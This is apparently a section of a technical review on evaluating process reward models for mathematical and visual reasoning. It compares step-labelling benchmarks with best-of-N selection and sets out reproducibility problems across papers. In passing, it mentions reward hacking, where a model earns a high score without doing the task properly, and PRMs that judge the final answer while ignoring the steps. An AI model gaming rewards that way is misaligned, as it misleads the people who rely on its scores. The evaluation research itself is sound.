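Best-of-N tests grade the final answer, so they measure step checking only indirectly. Step benchmarks measure it directly by scoring how well a verifier agrees with people who have marked the steps of each solution right or wrong. ProcessBench, PRMBench and VisualProcessBench each define agreement differently.

### ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed from easiest to hardest. Half of the solutions reach the right final answer. A verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. If a PRM gives numerical scores, the first step that scores below a cut-off counts as its prediction of the first error.

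The result combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it declares sound. The benchmark's F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy on flawed} \times \text{accuracy on sound}}{\text{accuracy on flawed} + \text{accuracy on sound}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a PRM that approves every solution scores zero. For example, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's public labels. It approved 95.0 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0 percent of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7.

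Finding errors is usually harder than recognizing correct solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a prompted judge had relatively low accuracy on flawed solutions and did worse on harder problems.

F1 also depends on the cut-off. For PRMs whose scores aren't probabilities, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. This gives those PRMs some advantage, because their cut-off is chosen using test data.

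### PRMBench: errors inserted on purpose

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and accepted more than 92 percent of the changes. Most of the labels therefore rest on what GPT-4o did when it inserted the errors.

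A verifier judges every step. In the published results, its PRMScore is the average of two F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50.0, and three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 problems. The best of the 25 models tested scored 68.8, and Qwen's 72B PRM scored 68.2.

Some steps labeled as errors are true but unnecessary. Qwen's 72B PRM averaged 54.6 on redundant and circular reasoning, compared with 73.9 on false or contradictory statements. A redundant step doesn't change the answer, so there is little reason to expect this part of PRMScore to predict selection accuracy.

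### VisualProcessBench: finding every wrong step

Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench alongside VisualPRM because they saw two problems with testing verifiers by best-of-N. The test takes a lot of compute, mainly because the generator has to write N solutions to every question. The result also depends on the generator, which makes it hard to compare verifiers that different teams tested with different generators.

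A shared candidate pool solves much of this, but the ranking may still change if a different generator produces the pool. A step benchmark also depends on the source of its solutions. VisualProcessBench reduces its dependence on any one source by using solutions from several vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The benchmark has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 labelled steps. Annotators marked 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as wrong and 2,674 as neutral, which means the step contains no reasoning or adds no information. A verifier has to find every wrong step, because newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes and a test that stops at the first error doesn't cover the later steps. The score is a macro F1, the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong steps, with neutral steps left out. Random guessing scores 50.0. VisualPRM scored 62.0, about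 the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash (62.3) and slightly above GPT-4o (60.3).

The human labels contain mistakes too. Thirteen people labeled the solutions in three days, about 73 per person per day, and the team reviewed about a tenth of them. One printed example asks for the range of house sales in eight cities. The solution correctly subtracts the smallest number, 81, from the largest, 97, to get 16, but the annotators marked every reasoning step as wrong, including the definition of a range. An error in the reference answer, which the annotators could see, may be the cause.

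### The Qwen team's reversal

Zhang and colleagues trained 7B PRMs on four sets of labels and tested each PRM on both measures. Selection accuracy is the average over their seven benchmarks, with eight candidates per problem. Majority vote scored 66.2 percent in the same setting.

| Training labels | Solutions | Selection accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
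| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the PRMs rank in opposite order on the two measures. The PRM trained on Qwen's own Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three at selection and the worst at finding errors, and the reverse was true of the one trained on human labels, which used less than a third of the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't judge a PRM by best-of-N alone.

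The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels (first row) is an exception to the pattern. It came last on both measures, so training on Monte Carlo labels doesn't generally improve selection while making step checking worse.

Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations for the reversal: generators sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps, most PRMs miss such steps, and some PRMs have come to judge the final answer rather than the steps.

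### Right answers from wrong steps

*ProcessBench* gives the clearest figures on how often solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step. The table also gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for how often three PRMs located the error in those solutions.

| Problems | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Math-Shepherd's PRM | PRM trained on human labels | Qwen's 72B PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
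| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 14.3% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 12.8% | 50.0% | 76.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 13.7% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 14.7% | 28.2% | 64.5% |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. No generator stood out as worse than the others. The Qwen team also had people read solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the generator in its selection tests, and again found more flawed solutions on harder problems.

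Best-of-N penalises an accurate step checker for rejecting flawed solutions with the right answer only if the pool has no sound solution with the right answer. If flaws occurred independently at the Omni-MATH rate, a single candidate with the right answer would be flawed 52 percent of the time, but four such candidates would all be flawed only 7 percent of the time. In practice, solutions to the same problem probably share flaws, so the 7 percent figure is likely too low.

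If this caused the reversal, the PRM trained on human labels should have fallen furthest behind on hard problems. But on OlympiadBench it selected slightly better than the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels (44.0 percent against 43.6). It trailed by 4.8 points on Minerva Math, or 13 of 272 problems, and excluding that benchmark shrinks its average deficit from 1.0 to 0.4 points. ProcessBench doesn't include Minerva Math, so its results don't rule out that flawed solutions with right answers are unusually common there. Alternatively, the Monte Carlo PRM may have learned more science, since its training problems weren't limited to MATH.

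### PRMs that miss the wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Only their own two released PRMs located the error more than half the time, averaging 53.9 and 58.1 percent over the four sources. The other nine averaged between 3.8 and 38.2 percent. (These averages give the seven GSM8K cases the same weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every case counts equally, Qwen's 72B PRM rises to 66 percent.)

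The team argues that this tolerance inflates selection accuracy, because a PRM that misses the flaw gets credit for picking the solution. But a PRM that missed wrong steps everywhere would also approve solutions with wrong answers, and would then select no better than chance. Tolerance raises selection accuracy only if the PRM is lenient towards solutions with right answers and strict towards the rest, so its scores must depend on something about the answer.

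### Low scores at the final step

Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. Qwen's released PRMs did this much less often. In a seven-step solution, a randomly placed minimum would fall on the final step 14 percent of the time. The final step usually states the answer, so the team concludes that these four PRMs behave more like outcome reward models.

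Song and colleagues describe a 16-step solution to a problem that asks for the product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8). Steps 8 to 13 use the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product, but step 15 still gives the right answer, 1/8. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored the six unhelpful steps between 72 and 79 out of 100, only slightly below the 77 to 88 it gave the seven correct steps before them. Its lowest score, 36, was for step 15.

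A low final score can also occur without a fault in the PRM. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. After a mistake, that chance often falls gradually, because the generator could still recover at first, and it reaches zero once the wrong answer is written. A PRM that detects the mistake immediately could therefore give its lowest score at the end. Analyzing right-answer and wrong-answer solutions separately would help to show whether this explains the low final scores.

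Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that a verifier can select well without locating errors. They also ran their 72B ORM on ProcessBench, having it score each solution up to each step. Its F1 was 38.9, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's 7B PRM, but it did better at best-of-N selection, with 68.9 percent against 67.6 percent. The ORM is ten times larger, so it may recognise more right answers from what it learned in training.

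### How much weight the reversal can bear

The selection results are weak evidence for the reversal. The best and worst of the three PRMs differ by one percentage point, measured with one generator and one set of candidates. The ranking also compares only PRMs that did worse than majority vote at selecting answers.

Whether selection and F1 rank the PRMs the same way also depends on the type of label. In an earlier experiment with a larger dataset, the PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels scored lower than the one trained on human labels on both selection (64.4 percent against 64.9) and F1 (40.2 against 56.5). The PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels had the same F1 as the soft-label one but scored higher than both on selection, at 65.5 percent.

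The gap on step labels is much larger, at 16 points of F1, but it partly reflects the cut-off. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels approved only 41.3 percent of the sound solutions, compared with 87.3 percent for the PRM trained on human labels. The Monte Carlo PRM is too strict here because a PRM that predicts success gives low scores to correct steps when the problem is hard, and a fixed cut-off then marks those steps as errors.

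*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in the labels themselves. Compared with ProcessBench's human labels, Monte Carlo labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems that the labelling model rarely solved. This kind of mistake wouldn't affect best-of-N selection, since the ranking doesn't change if every candidate's score falls because the problem is hard.

The PRM trained on human labels was still clearly better at finding errors on the harder problems. It located the error correctly in 35.7 percent of flawed OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 12.7 percent for the Monte Carlo PRM. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo PRM had the higher F1 (74.0 against 68.2). There is therefore good evidence that training on human labels improves step checking on hard problems, but only weak evidence that it makes selection worse.

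### Correlations across many verifiers

Three PRMs are too few to show whether the two measures usually agree, but several papers have tested enough verifiers to give better evidence. In the table, r is the ordinary correlation. Somers' D is the share of verifier pairs in which the one with the better step score also selects better, minus the share in which it selects worse.

| Test | Verifiers | Benchmark | Agreement with selection |
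|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 PRMs | ProcessBench | r = 0.84 |
| The same, without Qwen's two released PRMs | 9 PRMs | ProcessBench | r = 0.33 |
| Ding and colleagues | 11 PRMs | ProcessBench | r = 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | 7 PRMs | PRMBench | D = −0.05 |
| Song and colleagues | 13 PRMs | PRMBench | D = 0.28 |
| Song and colleagues | 13 prompted models | PRMBench | D = −0.15 |

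(The r values follow from the averages that the two teams published.)

PRMs that check steps better on ProcessBench have also tended to select better solutions in best-of-N. In the Qwen team's results, this pattern depends heavily on the team's two released PRMs, which lead on both measures. The pattern is steadier in the results of Ding and colleagues, who reran all the PRMs on one set of candidates and scored each solution by its lowest step score. Their correlation is still 0.71 without the two PRMs that learned from large model judges. Most of these PRMs also appear in the Qwen comparison, so the two results aren't independent.

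In Ding and colleagues' test, the 11 PRMs differed much less in selection accuracy, which ranged from 68.3 to 70.1 percent, than in F1 for finding step errors, which ranged from 26.6 to 74.3. The two scores were correlated, but a large improvement in finding errors came with very little extra accuracy. Because the accuracy range is so narrow, small chance differences can also change the PRMs' ranking.

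Song and colleagues emphasise the D of −0.05, which they take as a sign that PRMs are open to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Their larger comparison, with 13 PRMs and four benchmarks instead of two, gives a D of 0.28. If there are no ties, this means the verifier with the better step score is also better at best-of-N selection in 64 percent of pairs, which is weak agreement between the measures rather than a contradiction.

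MetaMath-7B, prompted as a judge, had a PRMScore of 49.7, about the same as guessing. Yet in the selection test it chose the right answer for 82.0 percent of MATH problems, compared with 68.0 percent for majority vote. A judge that can't tell right steps from wrong ones shouldn't beat the vote by 14 points. Unreadable answers may have lowered the vote's score, or different ways of writing the same answer may have been counted separately. A random-pick baseline would show whether the judge added anything. If it didn't, we would expect a low correlation between selection accuracy and PRMScore.

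In work on images, Wang and colleagues tested two prompted judges and three versions of their PRM on both VisualProcessBench and best-of-8, with step scores averaged. The two measures agreed closely.

| Verifier | VisualProcessBench | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | 34.2 |
| PRM trained on whether a step helped or hurt | 55.0 | 37.4 |
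| PRM trained up to the first wrong step | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| PRM trained on every step | 62.0 | 41.1 |

The verifiers rank in the same order in both columns. Both scores also fell when more of the continuations had to succeed for a training step to count as correct. These verifiers differ widely in quality, which makes agreement easier to detect, and the three PRMs share their training solutions. Still, the result shows that the two measures can agree when PRMs are trained on Monte Carlo labels.

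A benchmark can predict best-of-N performance very well if it tests nearly the same skill. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests how well reward models judge whole responses, without step labels. Across 113 reward models, its average score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N performance on tasks including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Best-of-N selection also requires judging whole responses, so this correlation is less surprising than one with a test of locating errors.

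### PRISM and plausible wrong steps

A PRM's agreement with human labels could also depend on which mistakes it makes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and that this does more damage than rejecting correct ones. On PRMBench, Qwen's 7B PRM recognised 95.4 percent of the correct steps but only 30.7 percent of the wrong ones.

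They trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1 percent of steps are correct but only 14.2 percent of solutions are correct throughout, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. Ordinary training fits each step's label separately, so a PRM can do well in training by favouring the label "correct".

Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs instead. Each pair has the same problem and the same earlier steps, followed by one right and one wrong next step. The training loss is

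$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}\bigr),$$

where r is the PRM's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is largest when the wrong step outscores the right one.

PRM800K provides about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the team takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, giving the final root before simplifying counts as a wrong next step. This raises the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training moves gradually from easy pairs to hard ones. The added pairs could teach the PRM to give low scores to correct solutions that skip steps.

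PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that were approved on PRMBench from 69.3 to 47.1 percent. Agrawal and colleagues also report a best-case improvement of 33 percent in best-of-N.

One explanation for why wrong approvals matter more uses a proven special case of the accept-or-reject limit, in which α is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. α is measured over whole solutions, while PRMBench measures the rate over steps. If a wrong solution had three wrong steps and the PRM missed each one independently, reducing the step rate from 69.3 to 47.1 percent would reduce α from 33 to 10 percent. Misses are probably correlated in practice, which would make the benefit smaller. PRMs also give graded scores, so the approval rate at a cut-off doesn't determine which solution ranks first.

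The bias isn't universal either. Agrawal and colleagues found that GenPRM-7B errs in the other direction, recognising 73.9 percent of the wrong steps but only 52.3 percent of the correct ones. Its PRMScore was 50.5, close to what guessing would get, although Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench with a single check per step. The same verifier can evidently score very differently on the two benchmarks, perhaps because only PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors.

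### When the reasoning has to be sound

For a user who only wants right answers, an outcome reward model that picks more of them than a careful step checker is the better tool. Selection accuracy on similar problems is then the right way to choose between the two.

The choice changes when someone relies on the steps themselves. A student may learn a false rule from a solution whose errors happen to cancel out, and a proof has no final number to compare with a stored answer. *ProcessBench* points out that reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers will also reward the flawed reasoning behind some of them.

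A PRM that guides a search also has to judge steps before there is a final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a PRM to choose among eight possible next steps at each point. Accuracy was 62.2 percent with Skywork-PRM-7B, 63.5 with Qwen's 7B PRM and 66.6 with Qwen's 72B PRM, and the three rank in the same order on ProcessBench. But the 72B ORM reached 66.5 percent by choosing among eight complete solutions, so even here better step checking gave no clear advantage in final answers.

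For these uses, a more suitable measure is the share of problems on which the selected solution has both a right answer and sound steps. Suppose two verifiers each select a solution with the right answer for 45 percent of olympiad problems, but 32 percent of the first verifier's right-answer solutions contain a wrong step, compared with 10 percent of the second's. Their selection accuracy is the same, but the first selects a sound solution for 31 percent of the problems and the second for 41 percent. Uesato and colleagues made this kind of measurement in 2022 by having people read the selected solutions, but they used GSM8K, where flawed solutions with right answers are rare. Repeating it on olympiad problems would be a much stronger test of whether a PRM's step checking improves the solutions it selects.

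## Comparing results across papers without a shared harness

A best-of-N test usually comes with only questions, unlike a step benchmark, which also includes stored solutions so that every team scores the same text. Teams running a best-of-N test sample their own candidates and grade the answers with their own software, so two papers can report best-of-8 results for the same generator and benchmark without having run the same test. A harness is shared code and data that removes these differences, so that only the verifier varies.

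### VisualPRM in two papers

Wang and colleagues built VisualPRM, and Chen and colleagues built VRPRM. Both groups used VisualPRM to select from eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B, and their tests share six benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in points.

| Benchmark | VisualPRM team: single attempt | Selected | Gain | VRPRM team: single attempt | Selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
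| MMMU | 56.2 | 60.2 | 4.0 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 3.3 |
| MathVista | 64.5 | 68.5 | 4.0 | 58.7 | 67.5 | 8.8 |
| MathVision | 17.0 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 5.5 |
| MathVerse (question inside the image) | 22.8 | 35.8 | 13.0 | 26.7 | 33.9 | 7.2 |
| WeMath | 23.5 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 30.0 | 35.8 | 5.8 |
| LogicVista | 36.0 | 43.8 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 41.2 | 6.0 |
| Average | 36.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 6.1 |

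VisualPRM gained 8.4 points in its developers' test and 6.1 in the later one. With the larger generators, the gain also shrank between the two tests, from 8.5 to 6.4 points with InternVL2.5-26B and from 5.6 to 3.8 with InternVL2.5-38B. The consistent drop of about two points suggests a difference in setup rather than chance. Ong and colleagues also found a smaller gain than the original when they retested with another generator.

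The gains on single benchmarks differ much more, mainly because the starting points differ. On WeMath, the two papers' selected accuracies are within a point of each other, but their single-attempt accuracies are 6.5 points apart, so the gain is 13.0 points in one paper and 5.8 in the other. On MathVista, the difference is reversed. Across the six benchmarks, the single-attempt accuracies differ by an average of 3.9 points, but the differences go in both directions and largely cancel out, so the two averages are almost the same.

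Wang and colleagues take some of their scores from the OpenCompass leaderboard, a public table of model results, without marking which ones. A leaderboard score may have been produced with a different prompt or temperature than the eight candidates were. If so, the gain over that score combines the effect of selection with the effect of the changed setup.

Their results for another generator, MiniCPM-V2.6, look like such a mixture. Replacing a single attempt with a majority vote among eight raised accuracy on MathVerse from 18.9 to 31.5 percent, but lowered it on MathVista from 60.8 to 58.9 and on MathVision from 23.4 to 21.7. Voting can lower accuracy, but changes this uneven are easier to explain if the single attempts and the candidates came from different setups. The problem seems small on average for InternVL2.5-8B, since picking at random from the candidates matched the single attempt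 to within 0.2 points.

The two teams also seem to have used different sets of questions. MathVision has 3,040 questions and an official subset of 304. All of Wang and colleagues' selected scores on MathVision, for every verifier and every N, match a whole number of right answers out of 304 (25.7 percent is 78). Chen and colleagues' scores for single attempts and for VisualPRM fit 3,040 questions and can't come from 304. Wang and colleagues' score of 17.0 percent for InternVL2.5-8B's single attempt can't come from 304 questions either, because 51 right answers make 16.8 percent and 52 make 17.1. It probably comes from a different run than the selected score beside it.

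The two papers may also have used different questions on MMMU. Chen and colleagues' figures for the single attempts and VisualPRM all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 150, the size of the benchmark's development set, but Wang and colleagues' 60.2 percent does not. Different questions don't explain the smaller gain, because VisualPRM still gained 9.5 points in one test and 7.0 in the other when MathVision and MMMU are excluded.

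The reported effect of adding candidates also differs. In Wang and colleagues' test, VisualPRM's average accuracy on MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and LogicVista rose by 3.0 points between N = 8 and N = 128. Chen and colleagues plotted results on the same four benchmarks with the same generator and reported that VisualPRM soon stopped improving as N increased.

### The same two teams on a step benchmark

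Chen and colleagues also ran VisualPRM on VisualProcessBench, using its developers' code and their cut-off of 0.85 for calling a step correct. They measured a macro F1 of 62.2, compared with the original 62.0, and none of the benchmark's five parts differed by more than 1.2 points. With stored solutions and labels and released code, they reproduced the result almost exactly, but the selection gain for the same verifier changed by more than a quarter.

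Stored data helps less when a team has to write its own prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 on this benchmark in Wang and colleagues' test and 53.6 in Chen and colleagues'. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 and 57.2 in the same two tests. The wording of the instruction could explain gaps of this size, as it did for the judges Khalifa and colleagues tested. OpenAI may also have changed the hosted GPT-4o-mini model between the tests.

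Copying figures from another paper avoids new measurement differences but can introduce mistakes. Chen and colleagues' table gives GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same five scores in the same order as Wang and colleagues' table, but the column headings are in a different order. GPT-4o's 56.3 is its MMMU score in the older table and its DynaMath score in the newer one. The overall scores match, so the mismatch affects only readers who compare individual benchmarks.

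### VRPRM's selection results

Chen and colleagues report far larger gains for their own verifier, VRPRM. They trained it in two stages, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it after each stage. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the six benchmarks with eight candidates.

| Generator | Single attempt | VisualPRM | VRPRM, first stage only | VRPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
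| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.9 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 58.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 40.6 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.9 | 52.7 | 62.8 | 72.0 |

With the 8B generator, VRPRM added 21.8 points and VisualPRM added 6.1. The largest gain was on LogicVista, where VRPRM raised accuracy from 35.1 to 72.9 percent. Majority vote probably doesn't explain much of this, because it added only 5.6 points on the same six benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' test.

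Judging how well VRPRM selected answers requires pass@8, the share of questions with a right answer among the eight candidates. On LogicVista, VRPRM recovered 84 percent of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection if pass@8 was 80 percent, but 63 percent if it was 95 percent. The main table covers 18 combinations of generator and benchmark but omits pass@8. A separate figure plots it for four of them, all with the 8B generator.

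Readers could also use the stored candidates to settle some questions about the arithmetic. Five of VRPRM's six MMMU scores, counting both training stages, aren't possible with the 150 questions that fit the other rows, and three aren't possible with MMMU's 900 validation questions either. A typing error, averaging over several runs, or leaving out questions without a readable answer could each explain this. The main result doesn't depend on these scores, because without MMMU the gain with the 8B generator would be even larger, at 24.6 points.

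The grading software also affects reported accuracy, because a verifier can gain accuracy just by preferring candidates whose answers the software can read. Publishing the answer the software extracted from each candidate would show how often this happened.

#### What the verifier received

VRPRM's training prompts contain the reference answer in both stages. A verifier also given the answer during selection could reach pass@8 by matching it, so the inputs at that point matter. In describing their step benchmark test, Chen and colleagues write, "The reference answer is never shown to the model." For best-of-N selection, they list the image, the problem and the complete candidate solution as the inputs to the written analysis, and their formula for the step scores doesn't include the reference answer either.

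By their account, VRPRM selects without the answer in its prompt. Every training prompt contained the answer, so removing it should, if anything, make the verifier worse.

#### What the verifier already knew

VRPRM started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model from a newer family than the InternVL2.5 generators. VisualPRM is about the same size but has an older base model. Comparing the two verifiers therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model. Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the comparison doesn't isolate the amount of training data.

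A verifier with a strong base model can select well without checking any steps, by solving the question itself and choosing a candidate with the same answer. Suppose the base model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, and for 90 percent of those the pool contains a candidate with the same answer. The verifier can then get at least 63 percent of the questions right. If a single attempt by the generator gets 35 percent right, the gain is at least 28 points.

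Chen and colleagues' worked example shows how a model can mix solving a problem with checking a solution. The question asks which of two sets a figure belongs to. VRPRM first works out the visual rule that separates the sets. It then scores the steps of a flawed solution near zero, starting with the one that miscounts the figure's shaded petals. VRPRM finds the mistake, but the rule it worked out would also have been enough to identify the better answer.

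The step scores are another reason to suspect that the gap in selection accuracy between VRPRM and VisualPRM reflects more than step checking. VRPRM's F1 on VisualProcessBench was 7.0 points above VisualPRM's, and its selection accuracy with the 8B generator was 15.7 points higher. In Wang and colleagues' test, VisualPRM's F1 was 14 points above that of a prompted InternVL2.5-8B, but its selection accuracy was only 7.9 points higher. This is only weak evidence, because a given difference in F1 doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in selection accuracy.

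A more direct test would have Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answer every question and then pick a candidate with the same answer. If that selected about as well as VRPRM, most of the gain would come from the base model's ability to solve the problems. The selection table includes neither this test nor the base model's accuracy. If the base model's accuracy is above 58.7 percent, a user would get better results by asking it directly than by having VRPRM choose among InternVL2.5-8B's solutions.

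The comparison between VRPRM's two training stages is easier to interpret because both use the same base model. Reinforcement learning added 8.5 to 9.5 points to selection accuracy, but part of that gain could have come from the 40,000 additional examples. Chen and colleagues checked this by continuing the first-stage training on the same additional examples, which lowered F1 on VisualProcessBench from 66.8 to 61.2. That result supports attributing the gain to reinforcement learning, but the selection table doesn't include the model from this check.

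Chen and colleagues also report that InternVL2.5-38B with VRPRM scored 72.0 percent, 16.8 points more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best proprietary model in their table. Gemini's score comes from a leaderboard, while InternVL2.5-38B made eight attempts and a second model, VRPRM, chose among them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at answering questions.

### Similar tests, different rankings

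Papers on text-only mathematics can be just as hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues, on the Qwen team, and Gadetsky and colleagues both compared Qwen's 7B PRM with Math-Shepherd's PRM at selecting from eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Qwen's PRM was 3.1 points ahead on average in Zhang and colleagues' test, even with the scoring rule that most favored Math-Shepherd's, but 0.2 points ahead in Gadetsky and colleagues' test.

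The averages cover different benchmarks, but both include OlympiadBench. Pass@8 on OlympiadBench was 59.6 percent in one test and 60.3 percent in the other, and Qwen's PRM scored 47.6 and 47.7 percent. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored no higher than majority vote (44.4 percent) in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it scored 47.1 percent in Gadetsky and colleagues' test.

A reader choosing between these PRMs would reach different conclusions from the two papers. The scoring rule may be responsible, since Gadetsky and colleagues used the last step's score instead of the product of the step scores. But using the last score wasn't the best rule for Math-Shepherd's PRM in Zhang and colleagues' test. So the candidates, the step boundaries or the grading may have mattered too, and the published averages can't show which.

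### Reproducing ThinkPRM's candidates

Adding a new verifier to an existing comparison requires the original candidate solutions or a way to recreate them. For ThinkPRM's best-of-N test on MATH-500, Khalifa and colleagues give the generator as "Qwen-2.5-14B". Qwen released both base and instruction-tuned versions of that model, and the paper labels some of its other generators "Instruct". The two versions can differ considerably in accuracy and in how they lay out a solution.

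A researcher using ThinkPRM as a baseline has publicly asked its team to confirm which generator it used and to share the candidate solutions for MATH-500 and the GPQA physics questions, so that the old and new results would differ only in the verifier.

Khalifa and colleagues released code that helps with part of this comparison. It builds on search-and-learn, a public library for sampling and searching with a verifier, and includes a settings file for each experiment in the paper. A user can rerun the whole procedure with one command, but each run samples new solutions.

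Sampling new candidate solutions can noticeably change a verifier's score. The MATH-500 test used 100 problems. Suppose a verifier always picks a correct solution on 60 of them, always picks a wrong one on 10, and picks a correct one half the time on the other 30, depending on which solutions the generator samples. Its score then has a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets of candidates, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. A new verifier could easily appear to beat ThinkPRM by 3.9 points without being better.

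Software versions and sampling settings can also vary. The installation instructions ask for version 0.4.8.post1 or later of SGLang, the program that runs the verifier, so versions may differ depending on when people install it. The short example on the code page samples one check at a temperature of 0.1 with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, while the settings for averaging use four checks at 0.4. Someone who copied the short example could cut off some of ThinkPRM's longer checks and underestimate the model.

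*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) documents that ordinary mathematics scores shift with the random seed, the sampling settings, the prompt format and even the hardware and software. Best-of-N runs two models, so these details can affect the result through both.

### Partial remedies

For its tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reuses the pool of candidates from the earlier work that introduced ImplicitPRM. Verifiers tested on this pool choose among the same correct and incorrect solutions, so they have the same maximum accuracy. Majority vote needs no verifier, so its accuracy is a quick check on the rest of the setup. If two teams use the same pool and their majority-vote accuracies differ by more than ties can explain, they are probably extracting or grading answers differently.

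A shared pool doesn't guarantee a fair version of every baseline. OmegaPRM has no official code, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used a third-party implementation to generate the training data for that baseline. The resulting PRM averaged 46.1 percent, below the 50.2 percent for majority vote. The low score could reflect a weak method, a poor match with the generators or a problem in the reimplementation. Using released model weights avoids reimplementation problems but brings back differences in base model and training data.

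Gadetsky and colleagues compare ten PRMs in a table that gives pass@8 and the spread between seeds, which lets readers see that the PRMs are too close to rank. The table has no majority-vote or random-selection baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of the PRMs helped.

Scores from different papers are much easier to compare when the benchmark stores the responses, because every reward model then scores the same text. RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model scores the better of two stored responses higher. RewardBench 2 usually stores four responses per prompt, one of them correct, so choosing at random gives 25 percent accuracy.

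Neither benchmark requires step scores, and four responses are too few to show what happens at N = 64. RewardBench 2's high correlation with best-of-N performance suggests that a small fixed set can be useful for a first comparison, but it can't replace a test on a large pool when two verifiers perform similarly.

### What a harness has to fix

None of these resources combines a large fixed pool, fixed grading and step-level scoring. A harness for PRM selection would need to fix at least the following:

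- **Questions:** the exact list and the version of the reference answers. The name "MathVision" isn't enough when it can mean 304 questions or 3,040.
- **Candidates:** the full text of at least 64 solutions per question, in a shuffled order, from several generators of different ability. Each should come with the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and token limit, and a note of whether the solution finished.
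- **Grading:** the extracted answer and a right-or-wrong mark for every candidate, stored with the text. Random pick, majority vote and pass@N then become constants that every paper can quote.
- **Steps:** one standard division of each solution, which a developer may replace only if the paper reports results with both.
- **Inputs:** exactly what the verifier receives, including the resolution of any image, with no reference answer.
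- **Scoring rule:** a separate set of questions for choosing how to combine step scores, and a rule for breaking ties.

The files would be small. With 64 solutions to each of 500 questions, the pool has 32,000 solutions, which come to about 130 megabytes of text at most if none is longer than 1,024 tokens. Long reasoning traces would take more space, but still far less than the weights of a typical verifier.

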